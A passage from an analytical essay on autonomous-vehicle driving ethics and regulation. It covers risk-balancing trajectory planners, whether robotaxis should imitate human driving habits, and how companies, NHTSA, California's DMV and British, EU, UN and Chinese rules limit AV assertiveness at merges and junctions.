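Engineers can build concern for who gets hurt into the planner. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a path exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, the planner rejects it unless every alternative is also unacceptable. It then chooses the path with the lowest total cost, which includes delay, discomfort and

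J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk to everyone, J_E measures how unequal the risks are, and J_M is based on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R reduces the weight on risks to people responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The w terms set how much each principle matters.

Geisslinger and colleagues hope that J_R, which discounts the risk to people who break rules, will discourage people from running in front of AVs and counting on them to stop. This is a poor deterrent, because it accepts a greater chance of injuring rule-breakers, including those who are merely confused, and it deters only people who know about it. The planner limits the danger by never discounting a person's risk completely. The researchers left J_R out of their evaluation because the simulated road users did not react to the AV.

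They tested the rest in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner that minimised only the AV's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner greatly reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists while leaving the AV's own risk similar. In simulated accidents, however, the total harm to people outside the AV was about the same with both planners.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the choice of principles. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), summarising the debate in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, write that some of the principles have lost their original context and that they can conflict with each other. Suppose one path gives an AV's passenger and a cyclist a risk of 2 in a million each, while another gives the passenger none and the cyclist 3 in a million.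 The second path has the lower total risk, but the first spreads the risk more equally. If J_B and J_E have equal weights and the other terms are left out, the planner takes the first path. That may well be the fairer choice, but the formula cannot show that the weights are right.

Tolksdorf and colleagues add that risk can look different to each road user. A cut-in may be safe according to the AV's sensors but alarming to a driver who didn't expect it. Their planner therefore averages the risk from the AV's point of view with its estimate of the risk from everyone else's. In 683 simulated scenarios, averaging raised the AV's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with a selfish planner, and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. A purely altruistic version did worst overall because it put so much risk on the AV.

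The planner was also assertive when other drivers could predict what it would do. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when they were fairly certain of its path, and slowed down to take a larger gap further back when they were not. The rule is sensible, but the researchers set the drivers' uncertainty by hand and the simulated cars never reacted to the AV, so they could not try to exploit its caution.

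### Should cars copy human drivers?

An AV could avoid surprising people by adopting their habits. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) argues that human drivers rely on unspoken norms that traffic laws cannot fully capture, and that AVs would fit into traffic more smoothly if they followed those norms too. Waymo's managers gave a similar reason for making their cars more assertive.

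People drive badly in predictable ways. A 2020 IIHS analysis of more than 5,000 crashes, reported by Automotive Fleet, estimated that AVs would avoid only about a third of them if they saw better than people and were never incapacitated but made the same decisions about risk. To prevent the rest, they would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. According to Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020), the industry replied that its cars could avoid some 72% of crashes because of how it designed them. That reply supports the IIHS's point, since the higher figure depends on AVs making safer choices than people do.

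Small risks also add up across a fleet. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) notes that people make these trade-offs case by case, while a company must encode them for all of its cars. Suppose one rolling stop in 10 million injures somebody. A driver who rolls through ten stop signs a day would injure someone about once every 2,700 years, on average. A fleet that gives 51,000 rides a day, with ten rolling stops on each, would injure someone about every 20 days.

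AVs should still copy human drivers' habits that help people coordinate, but not those that gain time by putting others at risk. Inching forward at a four-way stop shows others what the AV is about to do, which helps them even if they would rather go first. A rolling stop mainly saves the driver time, and it leaves a pedestrian unsure whether the car has seen her.

Breaking a rule can occasionally protect someone. Suryana and colleagues showed 18 AV experts a video in which an AV catches up with a slower cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. The oncoming lane is empty, and the AV's passenger will reach an important meeting on time if the AV keeps its speed. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the law, and the researchers conclude that AVs should be able to break a rule with good enough justification. Crossing the lines can give the cyclist more room, whereas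 squeezing past within the lane would obey the marking but endanger him. However, some of the experts came from the researchers' own networks, and their answers don't show what cyclists would accept.

Alternatively, human drivers could become more like AVs. Governments could require speed limiters or alcohol locks in ordinary cars. Nobody has a legal right to speed or drive drunk, though some people would object that these devices take away their freedom. The devices would make mixed traffic safer but do little about exploitation, because a driver can take an AV's turn while sober and well below the speed limit. Teaching drivers who goes first at a junction would address the problem more directly. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) warns that all the proposed ways of coordinating people and AVs have drawbacks for values such as safety,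 democracy or accountability.

### Where the two cases agree

Both arguments count against yielding when it creates danger. Suppose an AV stops on a street with two lanes in each direction, away from any crossing, to let a pedestrian walk in front of it. A driver in the next lane is doing 50 km/h, and the AV blocks his view of her until he is 15 metres away. If he takes a second to react, he will hit her at almost full speed. She would have been safer if the AV had driven on while she was still on the pavement.

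Stopping can also block people in an emergency. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) gives the example of an ambulance that needs a robotaxi to clear an intersection, and argues that a car can be safer on average and still cause a serious problem in an unusual situation. Neither side of the debate should want an AV to treat standing still as safe by default.

The two sides should also agree that an AV must brake for anyone already in its path, whoever has priority, and that it should make its intentions clear early. They disagree mainly about cases where the other person could still stop but might not. When that person is driving a car at low speed and the AV could also still stop, holding position is reasonable, because a mistake will probably delay both of them by only a few seconds. The AV should be quicker to give way to a pedestrian or cyclist, who would suffer nearly all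 the harm if it misjudged them.

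## Who sets the limit on risk-taking

A company's software settings and training data determine when an autonomous vehicle gives way and when it holds its position. In the United States, companies largely make these choices themselves, and regulators step in when the results look dangerous. Britain has passed a law that sets a driving standard in advance.

### Companies

Waymo does not seem to have needed anyone's permission to make its cars more assertive in 2025. It made the change through software updates, and Bindley reports that it also uses these to keep the cars from becoming a nuisance. Other road users learned of the change when they encountered the cars. Waymo's managers explained the new style to the Wall Street Journal about six months after outsiders had noticed it.

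California checks a company's cars mainly before they start driving without a person at the wheel. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for state legislators, explains that a company must first test its cars for 50,000 miles with a person at the wheel before the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) will let them drive without one. In late 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, or 50,000 miles about every four hours. The committee's paper mentions no requirement for a company to repeat those test miles, or to tell anyone, when an update makes its cars less likely to yield.

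Companies need California's approval to serve a wider area or use a new model of car. By August 2026, the DMV had approved both for Waymo, and the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) accepted the accompanying passenger safety plan. California therefore controls where a robotaxi drives much more closely than how it merges.

The DMV's new rules also changed what companies must report:

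| | Cars on a testing permit | Cars on a deployment permit |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Yes | Yes |
| Cars stuck in a traffic lane | Yes | Yes |
| System failures | Yes | Yes |
| Total miles | Yes | Yes |
| Hard braking | Yes | No |

Hard braking is the only reporting item that could show how often other drivers cut in, but companies don't have to report it for robotaxis in commercial service. Even for test cars, it counts only if the road has a speed limit of at least 35 mph and the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. In the recordings that Alhuraish and colleagues analysed, Waymo's cars typically slowed far more gently than that after a cut-in, so almost none of those cut-ins would appear in the reports.

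None of the required reports covers how small a gap the car will enter, how much weight it gives to other people's delay, or how often it loses its turn.

### Riders and owners

Tesla lets the person in the driving seat choose a driving style for its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system. The system needs a person to watch, so a car using it is not an AV. In October 2025, Tesla added a slow profile called Sloth and, about a week later, a fast one called Mad Max. In release notes quoted by the electric-car site Electrek, Tesla promised that Mad Max would have "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than an existing profile called Hurry.

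Some drivers soon reported on social media that cars in this mode could exceed the speed limit. According to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025), NHTSA contacted Tesla for more information and stressed that the human driver was fully responsible for driving and obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month, the agency had opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes. Those reports are poor evidence about Mad Max because NHTSA was already reviewing them when it asked Tesla about the mode.

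The profiles give drivers less control than their names suggest. Tesla decides what each one does, and drivers cannot tell from the line in the release notes how close Mad Max will cut in or when it will give way. A driver who selects it is legally responsible for manoeuvres she did not design and may not expect.

A robotaxi passenger could not take on that responsibility. Someone in the back seat can't brake and may not have seen the cyclist beside the car. If every passenger chose the most assertive setting, they would gain nothing over one another, because whenever one goes first, another has to wait. It seems reasonable to let riders choose a gentler ride or a slower route, but not how much room the car leaves other people on the road.

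### Federal recalls

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can force a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. When the defect is in the software, a recall usually means an update the company sends to the cars.

Tesla's rolling stop is the best example of a regulator influencing a deliberate choice of driving style. In October 2020, Tesla gave some early users software that let the car pass through an all-way stop without halting. The car could do this at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), and only if seven conditions held (Hill, 2022). Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and, the day after the second meeting, decided to disable the feature, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The recall covered 53,822 vehicles (NHTSA, 2022).

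Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. Musk may have been right about most individual stops, but the law requires a full stop, and that seems to have been enough for NHTSA to act without waiting for an injury.

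This check was still slow, since Tesla's cars had been rolling through stop signs for 15 months, and it did not resolve the problem. A year later, Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla was recalling all 362,758 vehicles with the software, partly because they might not stop completely at intersections and did not always follow speed limits.

Waymo's school-bus recall addressed a failure to give way. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a driverless Waymo passed a bus with its stop arm out. Texas officials counted at least 19 such violations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Waymo filed the recall in December, after it had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. The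 fleet would have driven about 9 million miles in the month before the update was complete.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for school buses and then moved off before the buses' lights had gone out. It also mentions that Waymo had designed its software to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If that is why the cars set off early, Waymo had applied a courtesy from ordinary traffic to a situation where the law requires cars to stay stopped.

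The update may not have been enough. The NTSB, a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, is looking into another incident involving an Austin school bus on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished updating the cars.

NHTSA has also acted against excessive caution. According to the Assembly committee's paper, the agency opened an investigation of Cruise in 2023 after complaints that the company's robotaxis braked hard without good reason and were hit from behind. NHTSA closed the investigation in August 2024, after Cruise recalled the software.

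Anyone who thinks a fleet drives too boldly can ask NHTSA to investigate. In September 2026, somebody sent the agency three videos and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis break speed limits in school zones. The agency opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). This process would do little for an AV that keeps losing its turn, because delay on its own is not a safety defect.

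### Police notices in California

The San Bruno officers who saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 had no way to cite a car without a driver. Assembly Bill 1777, which California's legislature passed in 2024, lets police issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company instead. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives 1 July 2026 as the starting date. The procedure has five steps:

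1. The officer may tell the AV's remote operator that a notice is coming.
2. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to company staff at the scene.
3. The company sends it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked the driving as a danger to others.
4. The DMV can ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering, and on its distance from anything in its path.
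5. The DMV decides what the company has to correct, if anything.

A DMV spokesman told the Miami Herald that the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the behaviour, because its hardware and software do the driving. Correcting the software has an advantage over an ordinary ticket because it changes every car in the fleet, while a fine changes one person's driving at best.

However, the notice itself carries no set penalty. The committee contrasts this with a human driver's ticket, which costs money and can eventually lead to losing a licence. A company that fails to forward a notice to the DMV on time can lose its permit, but the police don't have to send a copy, so the DMV may never learn of the notice.

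An AV can therefore face a more definite penalty for bad parking than for a dangerous turn. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, describes a Waymo driving around San Francisco in November with a parking ticket stuck to its windscreen. From 2028, California's Senate Bill 1246 will also allow fines of up to $10,000 when an AV obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

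There is little evidence yet of how well the notices work. The DMV does not seem to have published how many it has received or what companies changed as a result. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the department's most serious action against Waymo since July but does not mention any notices.

Notices could in time become a good source of information about assertive driving, because officers see illegal manoeuvres that don't end in a crash. They would still miss much relevant behaviour, since an officer can report an AV for failing to yield but not for legally entering a small gap. Notices also don't cover human drivers who take an AV's turn, though police can already give those drivers ordinary tickets.

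### The freeway order of November 2026

The DMV's strongest power is over a company's permit. Until April 2026, it could only suspend or revoke one. When Cruise's cars blocked streets and emergency crews in August 2023, the department did not want to shut the service down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The new rules also let it limit the number of cars, the roads they use or the hours they run, or require a person on board.

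On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The department found that the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The department also cited the Waymo that tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break on Interstate 280.

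The construction problem was well known. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled thousands of robotaxis in June to keep them out of construction zones, after NHTSA cited 13 cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May alone. Potter writes that Waymo had stopped its freeway rides in May and resumed them later in the year.

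The DMV announced the order on 17 November. Waymo replied that nobody had crashed or been injured on Route 101. It also paused its freeway rides outside California, which it had offered in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo continued to test on freeways with people behind the wheel.

On 20 November Waymo issued two recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning places where someone directs traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Hogan reports that Waymo is handling the problem with a software update. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it reopens the freeways to them, and it has not given a date.

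The DMV issued the order because Waymo's cars entered a closed road and tried to pass police who were holding traffic back. It did not object to how the cars merge, how closely they follow or what they do when somebody cuts in, so the order is not a ruling on how assertive an AV may be towards other drivers. A very timid AV could make the same mistakes if it misinterpreted the scene, and a higher courtesy weight would not help it recognise a closed lane.

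The order does show that a regulator can act quickly without waiting for a crash. The DMV restricted the permit six days after the Route 101 incident. It could use the same powers if it decided that a fleet was forcing other drivers to brake too often, provided it had the data to show this.

Cities have much less say. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority asked the Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's plan for citywide commercial service. The authority cited emergency calls about AVs blocking traffic, sometimes for hours. Waymo now operates throughout the city anyway. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that San Diego transport officials renewed their own request for more local control after the freeway order.

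### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission advise on changes to the law. In a 2018 consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles*, they asked whether it would ever be acceptable to program an AV to "edge through" pedestrians, so that a person who did not move would face some chance of injury, and if so, how to ensure that this happened only in appropriate circumstances. They asked similar questions about mounting the pavement and exceeding the speed limit.

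Suppose an AV meets a crowd leaving a football ground. A human driver would creep forward at walking pace, and people would move aside. This works partly because creeping shows where the driver wants to go, and many people are happy to make room once they know. It also works because nobody is sure the driver will stop. The commissions asked whether an AV should be allowed to maintain some of that doubt by being slightly dangerous.

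The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, but it does not specify who sets the limit on risk-taking. The principles must aim for AVs to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer. That wording is similar to the British test for careless driving, which compares a driver's conduct with that of a competent and careful driver, and it sets a higher standard than average human driving.

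A careful and competent driver is not timid. British driving examiners can fail a learner for hesitating too long at a junction, as well as for pulling out dangerously. The standard therefore offers some support for an AV taking its turn promptly, but none for frightening a pedestrian out of the way.

The Act also makes a company answerable for how its cars drive. If an authorised AV does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the regulator can order the company to put it right or impose a financial penalty, whereas California's notice has no set penalty. The government must monitor how well AVs meet the safety principles and publish an annual report. Monitoring could reveal that a fleet regularly makes other people brake, even if each manoeuvre looks harmless on its own.

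The Department for Transport called for evidence on the principles in June 2025. At the time, it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The Act requires ministers to consult groups that represent industry, road users and road safety, and to put the statement of principles before Parliament. Unless the final principles are much more specific than the Act, companies will have to decide whether a careful driver would close a gap to stop someone cutting in.

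### International, European and Chinese rules

UN Regulation 157 is more precise about merging. It sets a numerical limit on how hard a lane change may make an approaching vehicle brake, so anyone with a test track can check whether a car complies. The newer UN rules for fully automated driving are broader.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, is similarly broad. It requires an AV to adapt to the traffic around it, for example by avoiding disruption to the flow, while putting safety first. A manufacturer could cite this requirement to defend a moderately assertive merge. The requirement does not specify how long an AV may wait at the end of a ramp before its caution counts as disruption.

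China's ordinary traffic regulations require cars to take turns, one from each lane, where the number of lanes falls and the traffic ahead is queuing or moving slowly. Drivers changing lanes must not interfere with vehicles already in the lane they are entering. These rules allow an AV to take its turn and prohibit a driver from pushing in ahead of it. Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulations on intelligent connected vehicles, the police deal with the owner or manager when a fully driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

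An explicit order of priority lets the software determine whose turn it is, but it won't stop people from pushing in unless the police enforce it or other drivers dislike queue-jumping enough to keep them out.

### One merge, four ways to decide

Suppose a robotaxi drives every morning through a merge where two lanes become one. Drivers are supposed to take turns, but three extra cars always push ahead of it, so it loses 6 seconds at 2 seconds per car. The company has written an update that makes the robotaxi close the gap to the vehicle in front sooner, before anyone starts to move over.

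If the company is free to decide but has to pay for the crashes it causes, it will weigh their cost against the value of the time saved. Suppose an hour of robotaxi time is worth $30, so the 6 seconds the update saves per merge are worth 5 cents, and a minor crash costs the company $20,000. The update is then profitable if it causes fewer than one extra crash per 400,000 merges. If insurers blame the other driver for half of these crashes, the break-even rate doubles to one per 200,000.

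Liability is therefore a weak restraint on the company when people exploit its AV, because the driver who pushes in will often be the one at fault. The company also pays nothing when that driver avoids a crash by braking hard. Bad publicity may be a stronger restraint, and a company that remembers what happened to Cruise might prefer to lose the 6 seconds. The great advantage of letting the company decide is speed, because the people who decide already have the recordings and can correct a mistake with another update.

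A regulator could instead publish limits for every AV. Suppose the robotaxi is moving at 5 metres per second and wants to merge ahead of a driver who is doing 10 and takes half a second to react. If it may make her brake at up to 3 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of at least 6.7 metres, compared with 15 metres if the limit is 1 metre per second squared. In dense traffic, the limit could determine whether the robotaxi can merge at all.

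Outsiders can test published limits and object to them, but some published details could also help people exploit the car. A driver learns little about how to beat an AV from a ceiling on how hard it may make others brake, but from the exact distance at which it abandons a merge, she would learn how close she has to get. Regulators should therefore publish the limits that protect other people but not the conditions under which the car backs down. If a planner has learned its driving style and has no explicit settings to publish, regulators could publish its results in standard merging tests.

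Under a legal standard of conduct, the car should drive as a careful and competent driver would. Such a driver would close the gap in good time and take her turn, but would not accelerate to shut out someone already moving over. The update would probably be acceptable if the car left a safe distance. The standard gives a sensible answer here, and it also covers situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

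Under a standard of conduct, the company can't be sure what is allowed until a regulator or court has judged a similar case. A car that loses 6 seconds a day, or makes drivers brake a little harder than they would like, will never produce such a case. Courts also tend to judge one manoeuvre at a time, while a fleet repeats the same manoeuvre thousands of times. The standard works much better if the regulator also looks at the overall pattern, as Britain's Act requires.

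Public consultation would let people who never ride in robotaxis give their views, but the result could depend on whom the organisers ask. The Assembly committee cites a survey by the University of California, Berkeley, in which 72.5% of riders trusted AVs' safety, compared with 51% of San Francisco's pedestrians and cyclists and 47% of other drivers. Drivers who use the merge every day might also vote against an update that stops them from pushing in.

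Consultation is also far too slow for individual updates. The DMV took 20 months to get from the first draft of its new rules in August 2024 to the final version in April 2026, with a workshop, a public hearing and two revisions in between. The Teamsters, whose members include truck drivers, still sued over the part on driverless trucks, arguing that the process was so flawed that the DMV must repeal the rules (Teamsters, 2026). A consultation could settle broader questions, such as whether an AV may ever use the fear of injury to make a pedestrian move, or whether an empty robotaxi should give way more readily than one with passengers.

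For the car in the example, the best arrangement is probably a legal standard of careful driving with a published limit on how hard the AV may make others brake. The company could release its update without asking permission if it met both, but would have to withdraw it if the car broke either one in practice. The public should help set both, because most of the people who have to brake are not the company's customers.

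The regulator would also need to know what happens at merges. Companies could report how often other drivers go ahead of their cars when the cars have priority, and how hard other drivers brake when the cars go first. California's DMV can already request much of the necessary data on speeds, distances and braking, but only for a single incident after a police officer has issued a notice.
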